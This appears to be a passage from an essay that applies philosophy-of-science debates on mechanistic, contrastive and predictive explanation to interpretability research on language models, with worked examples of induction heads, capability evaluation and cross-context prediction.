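Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think the new criterion gives up what made the old one worth having. The old criterion was supposed to capture a relation other than causation, but the new one only finds intermediate causes. Touching the worm changes the input, whereas changing the capacity itself would mean something like rewiring the worm's brain. The old criterion was also supposed to separate good explanations from bad ones by identifying all and only the relevant parts, which the new one can't do because it never declares a part irrelevant.

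They also describe an imaginary system that meets all four conditions although the part never transmits anything from input to output. The system has two routes from input to output, one of them through the part, and three possible background conditions. In the first, the part is active whatever the input, and the output requires it. In the second, stimulating the part is enough to produce the output. In the third, the input activates the part, but the output depends entirely on the other route. An experimenter who happens to block the part in the first background condition, stimulate it in the second and record from it in the third will get every required result.

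The last of these objections matters most in practice. Someone who switches off a part of a language model on one set of prompts and records that part's activity on another set could make this mistake. Baumgartner and Casini point out that there is already a remedy, which is to keep the background fixed, block the other route, and see whether the input still makes a difference.

Their own theory, No De-Coupling, starts from the fact that refuted mutual manipulability, which is that whatever changes the whole also changes some of its parts. Maria Şerban and Sune Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, summarize the theory as an inference to the best explanation. No experiment separates changes in the whole from changes in its parts, and the best explanation of that failure is that the parts constitute the whole.

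### Which parts, and how much detail

Even if the experiments are sound, there are many ways to divide a system into parts. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, L. R. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that mechanists have not explained what makes one division better than another. Her example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitter, a chemical signal, at one end when it receives neurotransmitter at the other. In the textbook explanation, the neurotransmitter opens channels in the cell membrane and sodium rushes in, which opens more channels along the neuron until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release.

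A rival explanation divides the neuron into four equal chunks. The chemical changes the state of the first quarter, each quarter changes the next, and the fourth releases neurotransmitter. This accurately describes organized parts and real causes, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation. Another rival describes what every atom does, which is also accurate but far too detailed for any textbook.

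By Craver's criteria, scientists should be able to detect a real part with several independent devices and use it to change something else. The part should also exist outside contrived laboratory conditions and have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall finds that quarter-neurons meet each criterion. They also satisfy mutual manipulability, since altering a quarter alters the release and stimulating the neuron alters each quarter.

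Mechanists mostly point to scientific practice to settle what counts as a component. Machamer, Darden and Craver wrote that the components are whatever a field accepts as relatively fundamental. Franklin-Hall finds this about as informative as defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. Bechtel holds that once we know how the components behave and are organized, we usually have no reason to take them apart, because an account of their parts explains something else, namely how the components work. But mechanists also say that treating a system as a black box explains nothing. Franklin-Hall asks why, if opening the box once improves the explanation, opening it again doesn't improve it further.

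Ylikoski's paper suggests a better answer to half of the problem. He measures understanding by how many questions of the form "what if this had been different?" a person can answer. By this measure, the textbook account is better than the quarter-neuron account because it lets us work out what would happen if a toxin blocked the sodium channels, which the quarter-neuron account does not. But someone able to use the atomic account could answer even more such questions. The contrast in the question can limit the detail somewhat, as it did with the two laptops, but the right amount of detail still depends a good deal on the purposes of whoever is asking.

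### Two attention heads that continue a repeated sequence

Interpretability researchers must also choose which parts to use in their explanations, and they often choose attention heads, which at least have boundaries that engineers defined. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer contains several heads, and each head adds its results to the lists that later layers use.

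The best-known mechanism made of such parts is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, even if the tokens are nonsense. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made it famous in 2022 with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

A head decides where to get information by comparing lists of numbers. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position up to and including the current one. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, which is high when the two match. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on position *j* is

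$$w_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{\,q \cdot k_i}}$$

where *q* is the query, *k* stands for the keys and the sum runs over all the positions being compared. Finally, the head copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the text so far is "zop mek dul fip zop". The pattern suggests that "mek" comes next, and producing it takes two heads in different layers.

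The first head, in an earlier layer, puts nearly all its weight on the previous position. It copies the identity of the token there, so each position now contains information about which token came before it.

The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. Its query encodes the current token, "zop", and its keys encode the predecessors that the first head recorded. The only match is at position 2, because "mek" came after "zop". With made-up scores of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise, the comparison looks like this:

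| Position | Token | Predecessor recorded by the first head | Score against "zop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zop | none | 0 |
| 2 | mek | zop | 10 |
| 3 | dul | mek | 0 |
| 4 | fip | dul | 0 |
| 5 | zop | fip | 0 |

The weight on position 2 is *e*¹⁰/(*e*¹⁰ + 4), or more than 99.9%. The head therefore copies the token at position 2 and raises the model's probability for "mek" as the next token. Once "mek" is added to the text, the head copies "dul" by the same steps, because "dul" is the token whose predecessor was "mek". It then copies "fip", and so on for as long as the sequence repeats.

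Neither step depends on what the tokens mean or on whether they ever appeared together in training, so the heads can continue nonsense as well as English. The first head has to act before the second because, without its records, the second could match "zop" only with "zop" itself, and copying that token would produce "zop zop". This explanation is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, because recording a neighbor, finding a match and copying are all simpler than continuing an arbitrary sequence. It also meets the mechanists' standard, because each step happens in a part that researchers can locate and switch off.

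Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to do better on later text, for example by picking up a task from a few worked examples. They noticed that induction heads form suddenly during training, just when in-context learning improves sharply. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

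Later work has narrowed that claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. The researchers found little overlap between the top 2% of heads of each kind. Heads of one kind still tend to score fairly high on the other measure, so when the researchers switched off the top heads of one kind, they left on any that also ranked in the top group of the other kind. They concluded that function vector heads drive in-context learning.

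Whether function vector heads or induction heads matter more for in-context learning depends on what one means by the term. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports tests on three models: a standard model, one that had gained layers during training, and one that ran some of its layers repeatedly. The researchers disabled selected heads by replacing their output with its average. In all three models, disabling function vector heads impaired learning from a few examples more than disabling induction heads did. But when the researchers measured how well the models predicted each token of a 4,096-token text, the damage from disabling induction heads grew with position, and in the two nonstandard models it eventually exceeded the damage from disabling function vector heads. "In-context learning" therefore covers at least two capacities, and the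 two kinds of head contribute to them differently.

The two-head explanation is also incomplete for richer patterns. If "zop" came before "mek" in one passage and before "lup" in another, the simple mechanism splits its weight between "mek" and "lup". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies sequences in which what follows a token depends on a hidden context of this sort. The researchers found heads whose activity revealed the context. Switching these heads off worsened both the model's predictions and the behavior of its induction heads, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads hurt the predictions much less. None of these corrections affects the explanation of how two heads continue "zop mek dul fip".

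### When a model has a capability

The induction head can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a prompt contains "23 + 34 = 57" and later ends with "23 + 34 =". The head copies "57" because it came right after the earlier "=". The answer is correct, but the same two heads would also favor "57" if the prompt ended with "24 + 34 =".

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin offer a definition that handles such cases. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it tried. They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model has intentions. A model counts as trying to add when adding is the best explanation of its output.

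Their main test for this uses only inputs and outputs. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change, but stay the same when someone rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that copies "57" fails the first part. A model that follows an instruction to name a random number between 50 and 60 may also output "57" by chance, but it fails the second part, because rewording the question may well change its answer. A model can pass both parts and still give wrong answers, in which case it is trying to add and failing.

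To find out whether a model has a capability, the evaluator asks many questions, discards the answers on which the model wasn't trying, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct. The evaluator repeats this under various background conditions, including different prompt wordings and ways of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may therefore still have the capability, since a refusal is not a failed attempt and another prompt may get an answer. If the developer adds a filter that blocks every such answer, the filtered product lacks the capability, but the model inside it still has it.

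Harding and Sharadin treat memorized answers similarly. They cite research showing that GPT-4 had memorized much of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score on that set is not evidence that it can reason about causes in general. But if a company only asks a model questions whose answers the model has memorized, they are willing to say that the model has the narrower ability to answer questions in that setting.

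The definition is a conditional, as expected for a capacity, and does not mention parts. M1 and M2 can both multiply by this standard. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions. The test is also of little use where almost any rewording changes the task, as in translation. They suggest that in such cases an evaluator may have to look inside the model and intervene on what it computes.

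## Whether the two kinds of explanation compete

An explanation can be both contrastive and mechanistic, because "contrastive" describes the form of the question, which has a foil, while "mechanistic" describes the content of the answer, which cites parts and their organization.

Questions about events and questions about capacities can each come with or without a stated foil:

| | No stated foil | Stated foil |
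|---|---|---|
| Event | Why did the glass break? Somebody hit it with a hammer. | Why did it break today rather than yesterday? The hammer blow came today. |
| Capacity | What makes the glass fragile? The bonds between its atoms let small cracks spread. | Why is this glass fragile while that one is not? The other glass has a compressed surface, which keeps small cracks from spreading. |

The tougher glass is tempered, meaning its maker heated it and then cooled the surface quickly. The cooling explains how the glass became tough, and the compression it left behind explains why the glass is tough now. Ylikoski recommends stating the foil, the alternative to the fact being explained, to find out which explanation a questioner wants. If the fact and foil are capacities, such as being tough and being fragile, the answer has to cite the glass's present parts. If they are events, such as becoming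 tough and staying fragile, it has to cite earlier events.

The same four questions arise for a language model that reads "zop mek dul fip zop" and continues with "mek". We can ask why it produced "mek", or why it produced "mek" rather than "dul". We can also ask how it is able to continue repeated sequences, or why it can do so when a copy with one attention head switched off cannot. If the switched-off head is the one that records which token came before each token, an explanation that cites it is contrastive, mechanistic and about a capacity.

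### Whether every explanation is contrastive

Contrastivists such as van Fraassen and Garfinkel would keep the "no stated foil" column but argue that every question in it has an implicit foil. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, illustrates their argument with the question of why a sample of copper burned green. Like the question about Adam and the apple, it has several readings that need different answers, so contrastivists conclude that it has no satisfactory answer until somebody specifies the foil.

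Their opponents reply that someone may want to know what produced the green flame without having another color in mind. A contrastivist can insist that the foil is then the absence of a green flame, but Shan finds this reply ad hoc. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben thinks that "rather than not" adds nothing to a question.

Ruben and other non-contrastivists try to reduce contrastive explanations to ordinary ones. The simplest way is to read "why P rather than Q?" as "why P and not Q?" But when P and Q exclude each other, "P and not Q" amounts to P alone, so on this reading anyone who answers the contrastive question should also have explained P. In Lipton's counterexample, he goes to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when he could have seen *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't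 explain why he went out.

Ruben reads "P rather than Q" as roughly "P happened and prevented Q." This fails for Jones and Smith, since Jones's paresis did not prevent Smith from getting it. Hitchcock reads the question as "why P, given that either P or Q?" This handles the theater example, because if Lipton was going to see one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which. Shan considers this reading the most promising but doubts that it refutes contrastivism. A contrastivist can accept it and point out that the "given that" clause reintroduces the foil.

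A third position is that the two camps disagree only about words. Shan credits it to Victor Gijsbers, who regards a contrastive explanation as part of a complete one. On this view, we would have a non-contrastive explanation of a fact only after answering every possible contrastive question about it. Shan objects that nobody could answer them all, so no actual explanation would be non-contrastive. Shan suspects that neither "contrastive" nor "non-contrastive" captures the nature of scientific explanation, though the usefulness of stating a foil remains worth debating.

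Neither position in this dispute is a reason to treat contrastive and mechanistic explanations as competitors. If every explanation is contrastive, then mechanistic explanations are too. If contrastive explanations are really just ordinary explanations, then they are not a separate kind that could compete with mechanistic ones.

### One theory for causes and parts

Ylikoski defends contrastivism on practical grounds. He doesn't claim that people always have a foil in mind, only that they should, because a vague research question often turns out to be several smaller ones that scientists can hope to answer. He also argues that the same basic theory covers events and capacities. On this theory, we explain something by citing what it depends on, meaning what would have had to be different for it to be different. An explanation then has this form:

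*a* rather than *a*\* explains *b* rather than *b*\*, in context *U*

If *b* is an event, *a* is an earlier event, such as the hammer blow. If *b* is a capacity, *a* concerns the parts or their organization, such as the faster laptop's extra memory. The context *U* contains whatever the fact and the foil have in common, so choosing a foil also determines what to treat as background. Absences fit the same form, since a missing component can explain why a machine can't do something, just as a lack of rain can explain a famine.

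Some explanations combine causal and constitutive dependence. In the gene experiments on mouse embryos, researchers explain a capacity of the adult mouse by citing a part of the embryo, so the dependence takes time, as causation does. An AI researcher could do something similar by removing a layer from a network before training and testing what the trained network can do. Ylikoski concludes that causal and constitutive explanation are distinct but not always separate.

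Mechanists have had a similar argument with interventionists, who follow James Woodward's theory that, roughly, *X* causes *Y* if changing *X* from outside would change *Y*. Woodward and Michael Rescorla criticized mechanists for implying that the ideal gas law explains nothing. The law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature (*R* is a constant) and doesn't mention molecules.

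In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver reply that the critics treat two questions as one. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law helps explain why it popped, because it tells us roughly how the volume would have differed at another temperature. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only states that fact more precisely. To explain the expansion, we have to describe what the molecules do.

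Siegel and Craver apply the same distinction to models of perception that predict what someone will see from the light reaching the eye and expectations learned from experience. Such a model can help explain why John saw a green circle on one occasion, but it can't explain why his visual system behaves as the model predicts. That requires an account of his brain. Similarly, a formula that accurately reproduced a neural network's loan decisions could help explain one refusal, but it wouldn't explain what in the network makes it score forms that way.

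Siegel and Craver therefore think the two theories should be treated as complementary. Craver's account of mechanisms already relies on Woodward's theory of causation, and it adds the explanation of capacities, which Woodward's theory had largely left out.

The combination still lacks a test of whether a brain region is relevant to a mechanism. If people can no longer recall certain memories after surgeons remove a region, that region may have had nothing to do with memory, because the surgery may have caused swelling in a neighboring one. If stimulating a region brings memories back, the stimulation may have spread to a neighboring region that produces the recall. Siegel and Craver point out that claims about what would happen if a region were removed or stimulated can be true without revealing anything about the mechanism. Ylikoski offers his theory as a sketch, and a full version would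 need the test of relevance that Craver and his critics are still arguing about.

### From a mechanism to an event, and back

Once researchers know a mechanism, they can explain a single event by adding its circumstances. The two heads, together with the text "zop mek dul fip zop", explain why the model favored "mek" and why it favored "mek" rather than "dul". If the last token had been "mek", the second head would have matched position 3 and copied "dul". Someone who had only tried both texts could cite the same difference in the last token but couldn't explain how it changed the output.

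Much interpretability research already begins with single events. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind one specific token. Explaining behavior that spans many tokens remains difficult.

Inferring a mechanism from single contrasts is harder. If a researcher switches off an attention head and the output changes, the head's activity explains why the model gave its original output rather than the new one. Hu and colleagues warn that this shows that the head matters, but not what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, which suggests that the birds need the region to sing. Yet finches with permanent damage to it recover their song. The sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits further along. In language models, switching off a head can instead understate its importance, because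 later parts of the model can partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies with the input.

Several contrasts together can reveal how parts are organized. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor region on both sides of the brain predicted which movement the mice would make. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern of activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. The two results together, but neither alone, suggest that either side can maintain the activity by itself and restore it in the other.

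Contrasts between inputs are evidence too, even if nobody looks inside the system. Williams and colleagues recommend cataloguing odd cases and patterns of breakdown, because different methods of doing the same task tend to fail in different ways. The timing of Cummins's machine M2 was this kind of evidence.

Inferences like these rest on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers tended to offer measurements, such as the effect of switching off a part, as support for those claims without stating what must be true for the inference to work. The ten papers were hand-picked, but two people checked 30 papers and found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

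### Two ways to classify explanations of AI

Some of the opposition in AI is between groups of researchers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a clash between mechanistic interpretability researchers and academics already studying the interpretability of language models, although they had similar goals. The word "mechanistic" became partly a label for one of the groups, so it matters how writers define it.

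Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by purpose, using four names:

| | Particular | General |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Diagnostic: what led to this output | Expectation: what kinds of output the model tends to give |
| Social | Explication: what helps this person understand the output | Role: whether the model is suitable for its job |

An engineer tracing an error needs a diagnostic explanation, while a regulator asking whether a bank should use the model at all needs one about its role. Yao compares the diagnostic kind to an aircraft's flight recorder. Crash investigators start with its data, but they must also consider the crew, maintenance and regulations. No kind of explanation replaces another, though some depend on others. An explanation that doesn't match what the model did is a poor one, even if a customer finds it perfectly clear.

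Yao uses "mechanistic" very broadly. The diagnostic kind of mechanistic explanation includes LIME and Shapley values, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Both can work by varying the input and recording the output, without examining the model's internal parts. By Siegel and Craver's standard, such results can't explain the model's capacity, though they may help explain an event.

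Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the term much more narrowly. For them, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the neural network itself and not the product built around it. The product may pick words at random according to the network's probabilities, use other software or combine several networks.
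2. It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
3. It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
4. It is falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that other explanations are worse. For example, they think reading the reasoning a chatbot writes out before its answer could well be useful, even though it fails the first condition.

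None of the conditions excludes foils or single events. "You would have been approved if you had earned 50" fails the third condition because it leaves out every step between the form and the decision. The explanation of why the model favored "mek" rather than "dul" includes the intermediate steps. However, the first condition limits which events such an explanation can fully cover. If the product picks each word at random according to the network's probabilities, the network explains why "mek" was likely, but doesn't fully explain why it appeared on the screen, because that also depends on the random draw.

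A step-by-step explanation of a single event can also be useless. A complete record of the network's calculations on one input proves that it gives a certain output, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a record is typically neither concise nor illuminating. They want to explain how networks generalize, that is, how they use regularities in the training data to handle new data, so they assess an explanation over a range of inputs. Its explanatory faithfulness is the degree to which the intermediate results it specifies match the network's at each layer, while behavioral faithfulness requires only the same final outputs. Describing M2 as doing school multiplication would predict all its answers but get its intermediate steps wrong.

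The third condition fits some capacities badly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example "The cube is heavy because it is made up of tungsten atoms", which they don't count as causal-mechanistic because it has no steps. On Ylikoski's account, there are no steps to find, because parts don't bring about a capacity through a process that takes time. A better answer would mention how heavy the atoms are and how closely they are packed, but it still wouldn't have steps. The problem is less serious for neural networks, because the capacities that interpretability researchers study are exercised in computations that have steps.

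### What a single contrast takes for granted

The remaining difference is partly in how much each explanation covers. A single contrastive explanation assumes a particular context, as the loan applicant's explanation assumes her debt of 20. Ylikoski uses the term "mechanical explanation" only for a fuller account of why the dependence holds and how it changes with the context. Someone who knows the bank's rule can work out that the applicant would have needed an income of 60 if her debt had been 40. Someone who also knows how the model computes the score can say what would happen if an engineer changed one of the model's parts.

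The fuller, mechanistic explanation takes more work. Barez and colleagues report that analyzing large models and complex behavior takes much more time and resources, partly because the relevant computations may be spread across many components. A bank can skip that work and still find a small change to one applicant's form that would have reversed its decision. It could do the same for other applicants, but none of these contrasts would show how the model gets from the form to the score.

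## Philosophical arguments about prediction in new situations

Explaining one event can help someone predict others, and many mid-twentieth-century philosophers thought it always should. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the circumstances at the time. For example, Newton's laws explain where a cannonball landed, given the angle and speed at which it left the cannon. Douglas points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that a gunner could have used the same deduction before firing. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had it before the event could have used it to predict the event. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

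One of Hempel's examples makes the thesis look attractive. In the seventeenth century, people knew that a suction pump could not raise water more than about 34 feet. Evangelista Torricelli explained this by the weight of the air, which presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe until the column of water presses back equally hard. Mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so if Torricelli was right, the air should hold up a column of mercury only 34/14 feet high, a little under two and a half feet, and it did. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air overhead, and Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a barometer up the Puy de Dôme.

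Michael Scriven replied that we can often explain an event only after it has happened. Suppose a bridge collapses. Engineers find signs of metal fatigue and rule out the only other possible causes, an excessive load and outside damage. They conclude that fatigue brought the bridge down. But they know that the fatigue was severe enough only because the bridge fell, so they couldn't have used this explanation to predict the collapse. (The paresis case is similar, since the syphilis explains an illness that a doctor would have bet against.)

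Hempel answered that the thesis is conditional: the explanation would have worked as a prediction if somebody had known everything in it beforehand. Scriven's bridge example doesn't refute that, but his practical point still holds. An inspector who learns that fatigue destroyed one bridge knows to check the others for fatigue, but not how much they can withstand.

Hempel also described what would make prediction possible. Strong ultraviolet light gives some people skin cancer but leaves many others unharmed. When someone gets cancer after heavy exposure, Hempel suggested, the full explanation cites both the exposure and the person's sensitivity to radiation. Sensitivity is a capacity, and at first the cancer is the only evidence for it. With an independent test for sensitivity, doctors could predict the cancer. Knowledge of the mechanism might provide such a test, for instance if doctors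 learned which process in the skin cells works differently in sensitive people.

The converse of the thesis, that every good prediction explains, was even harder to defend. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect rain, but it doesn't explain why it rains. By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis, and Douglas thinks they overreacted when they stopped connecting explanation with prediction at all. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out a paragraph saying that potential predictive force is what makes scientific explanation important.

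Douglas proposes judging a scientific explanation by whether it helps people generate new predictions that they can test, and being suspicious of one that only accommodates what they already knew. She is not trying to revive the thesis. She counts a claim about the past as a prediction if the person making it doesn't yet know the answer. "You would have been approved if you had earned 50" barely passes this test, because it predicts the result for only one form.

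### Invariance and explanatory depth

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock have a more precise account of how much an explanation lets us predict. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, so a generalization can have exceptions, or hold only in a limited region, and still be invariant enough to explain something. This suits sciences such as biology and economics, which have few strict laws.

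Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the example of a plant whose height *Y* depends on the water *X*₁ and fertilizer *X*₂ that it receives:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

The numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the amounts of growth added by each extra unit of water and fertilizer, and *U* stands for unknown sources of error. If *a*₁ were 2 centimeters per liter and *a*₂ were 0.5 centimeters per gram (made-up figures), giving the plant 3 more liters of water and 4 more grams of fertilizer would have made it about 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 centimeters taller. Hitchcock and Woodward count the equation as explanatory because it correctly describes what would have happened under such changes, even though it is nothing like a law of nature.

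A linear equation relating a plant's height to the total water it receives gives only a shallow explanation, because it holds in a limited range of circumstances. It fails, for example, if a gardener pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. Replacing total water with a separate variable for each week could improve the equation by accounting for timing. A theory of the plant's physiology should hold in still more circumstances, including those in which height no longer increases linearly with water. On this account, one relation explains more deeply than another if it continues to hold under more interventions. Watering with a high-pressure hose doesn't count as an intervention on the water, because the hose also affects height by damaging the plant.

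A relation can also become deeper by turning something that people had taken for granted into a variable. Galileo's law says that an object dropped near the ground falls *h* = 4.9*t*² meters in *t* seconds, which is right on Earth and wrong on Mars. Newton's theory includes the planet's mass *M* and radius *R*. For a short drop it gives

$$h = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{GM}{R^2}\,t^2$$

where *G* is a constant. Putting in the Earth's mass and radius gives Galileo's 4.9, and putting in those of Mars gives about 1.9. Someone who knew only Galileo's law would have had no warning that it would fail on another planet. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

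They also require a relation to hold throughout some neighborhood of the actual values. A formula that gives the right falling time from ten particular heights but the wrong time from every height in between would fail this requirement. A counterfactual explanation of a neural network's output names only a single altered input, so it doesn't guarantee that the relation holds for nearby inputs. The bank's simple rule would also approve the applicant with an income of 51, but a network's score might go up at 50 and down again at 51.

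According to Hitchcock and Woodward, simple generalizations in biology and the social sciences, based directly on observation, are often more accurate in their own domain than deeper theories. A gardener who has fitted the equation to her own greenhouse may well predict next month's heights better than a plant physiologist could, but she loses this advantage when she changes something the equation leaves out.

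The most detailed explanation need not be the deepest. In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) argues that explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics. If something like that is right, a full list of a network's weights doesn't necessarily explain its behavior more deeply than a description of a few well-chosen parts.

### When a program works in one place and not in another

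Hitchcock and Woodward are interested in what the same object would do under other conditions. They think it is a mistake to measure an explanation's depth by how many other objects its generalization covers. The plant equation could therefore be fairly deep for one tomato plant and false for a cactus. Applying an explanation to a different system requires a further argument.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, often uses the example of two nutrition programs, which she and Jeremy Hardie discuss in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). In the 1980s the World Bank helped fund a program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Workers weighed young children, gave extra food to those who were growing poorly, and taught their mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell. In the 1990s the Bank backed a similar program in Bangladesh, but evaluators later found it had done little to improve children's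 nutrition.

The usual explanation is that mothers in Tamil Nadu generally decided what their children ate, while in much of rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and a mother-in-law often ran the kitchen. The program in Bangladesh therefore taught mothers who couldn't act on what they learned. Some families also treated the extra food as a replacement for the child's meals at home, or shared it with others.

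Cartwright concludes that evidence that a program worked somewhere doesn't show that it will work elsewhere. The program also has to be able to play the same causal role in the new place, and the other factors it needs have to be present there. "Teaching mothers improves children's diets" was true in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. "Teaching the people who buy and hand out the food improves children's diets, if they put the children first" could be true in both. The second principle applies more widely because it is more abstract, but using it requires finding out who buys and hands out the food.

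A contrastive explanation of the Indian results could have been correct. If children in villages with the program grew better than children in similar villages without it, the program made the difference. A planner in Bangladesh who knew only that would have been too optimistic, while one who also knew how the program worked would have had a reason to ask about mothers-in-law. But the explanation based on household roles, like the explanation of the collapsed bridge, was given by people who already knew the outcome, so it is not evidence that anyone who understood the mechanism would have made the right forecast.

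### Steel's way out of the circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel tried to explain how knowledge of a mechanism could support such a forecast. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by a mold that grows on peanuts and corn. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant. Toxicologists wanted to know whether people are more like rats or mice in this respect, but they could not test this by feeding people aflatoxin.

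In the liver, enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive compound that can bind to DNA and damage it. Other enzymes neutralize that compound before it does harm. Rats and mice are similar at the first stage, but mice are much better at neutralizing the compound. Researchers therefore only needed to compare people with rodents at the second stage, and studies of human liver tissue showed that people are less like mice there. Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to aflatoxin's effects on people.

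He calls this method comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism in the system that is easier to study, then compares it with the target's mechanism at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in ways that matter.

The method has to avoid circular reasoning. It seems that we must already know how the mechanism works in people to know that rats share it, but then we wouldn't need to study rats. Steel answers that partial knowledge of the mechanism in people can be enough. Researchers don't have to compare stages where they have good reason to expect similarity. They can often skip early stages too, because an early difference can affect the outcome only through later stages, so comparing a late stage will reveal it.

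This answer assumes that the outcome has to go through the stage that researchers compare. If aflatoxin could also cause cancer by a route that bypassed that stage, the comparison would miss that route. The answer also assumes that researchers know where differences are likely. In this case they knew because they had already studied two species that responded differently. With only the rats, they would have had much less idea where to look. The method supports the claim that aflatoxin can cause cancer in people better than it supports an estimate of how many cancers a given dose would cause, since small differences at many stages could add up.

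For the nutrition program, the equivalent would have been to ask a few dozen families in Bangladesh which family member bought the food and which one served it. That would have cost very little and could have been done before running the program.

### Kästner and Crook's argument

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply the case for mechanisms to neural networks. They think that most research on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer strategy", in which researchers develop many separate methods and choose one to suit each user and purpose. Their argument against relying on this strategy alone has roughly five premises:

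1. People who deploy an AI system in a high-stakes setting need to anticipate what it will do with new inputs, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.
2. Explanations of single outputs identify which features of an input mattered, or which change would have produced another result. They don't show how the system's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so they don't let anyone predict its behavior in novel contexts.
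3. Collecting more of these explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the results remain unconnected.
4. Knowledge of a system's functional organization, meaning how its relevant parts work together, does let people predict and control its behavior in new situations.
5. Researchers can discover the functional organization of a trained network.

They conclude that AI researchers should also study networks the way biologists study organisms, by breaking a behavior down into simpler functions, locating those functions in parts of the system, and testing the result by intervening.

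The first premise is hard to dispute. They support the fourth mainly with the record of the life sciences, where good mechanistic explanations have improved prediction and control, and with the image model CLIP, whose internal parts made a strange weakness easy to explain. They support the fifth with research that identified curve detectors in another image model.

An argument about explanation in general supports part of the second premise. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that an explanation of an event should leave out every detail that made no difference to whether it happened. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the explanation of why a window broke omits most details about what struck it, because they affected only how the glass shattered. Omitting them improves the explanation, but someone who wants to predict how the next window will shatter needs some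 of them.

The second premise, however, is too strong if it covers all novel inputs. The loan applicant's explanation correctly predicts what the bank would do with one form that nobody has submitted. The premise is true if "novel contexts" means forms that differ from hers in ways the explanation doesn't mention.

The fourth premise has a different weakness. Kästner and Crook want holistic explanations, which capture the whole functional structure of a trained model. A complete explanation of this kind would surely support predictions. But the curve detectors belong to the first five layers of one network, so their example shows only that researchers can understand a part. Whether an account of one part helps with prediction depends on what the rest of the system does in the new situation.

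The Bangladeshi mothers show one way this can go wrong. They learned the same lessons as the mothers in Tamil Nadu, but their knowledge had a different effect because other people controlled the food. Similarly, an attention head might do one job on the prompts researchers used to study it and contribute to something else on other prompts. Kästner and Crook reply to worries about breaking networks down into components that the parts need not be neurons or layers, and that researchers can look for structures spread across many of them. This makes researchers more likely to find parts with stable roles, but it doesn't show that those roles will hold on inputs nobody has tried.

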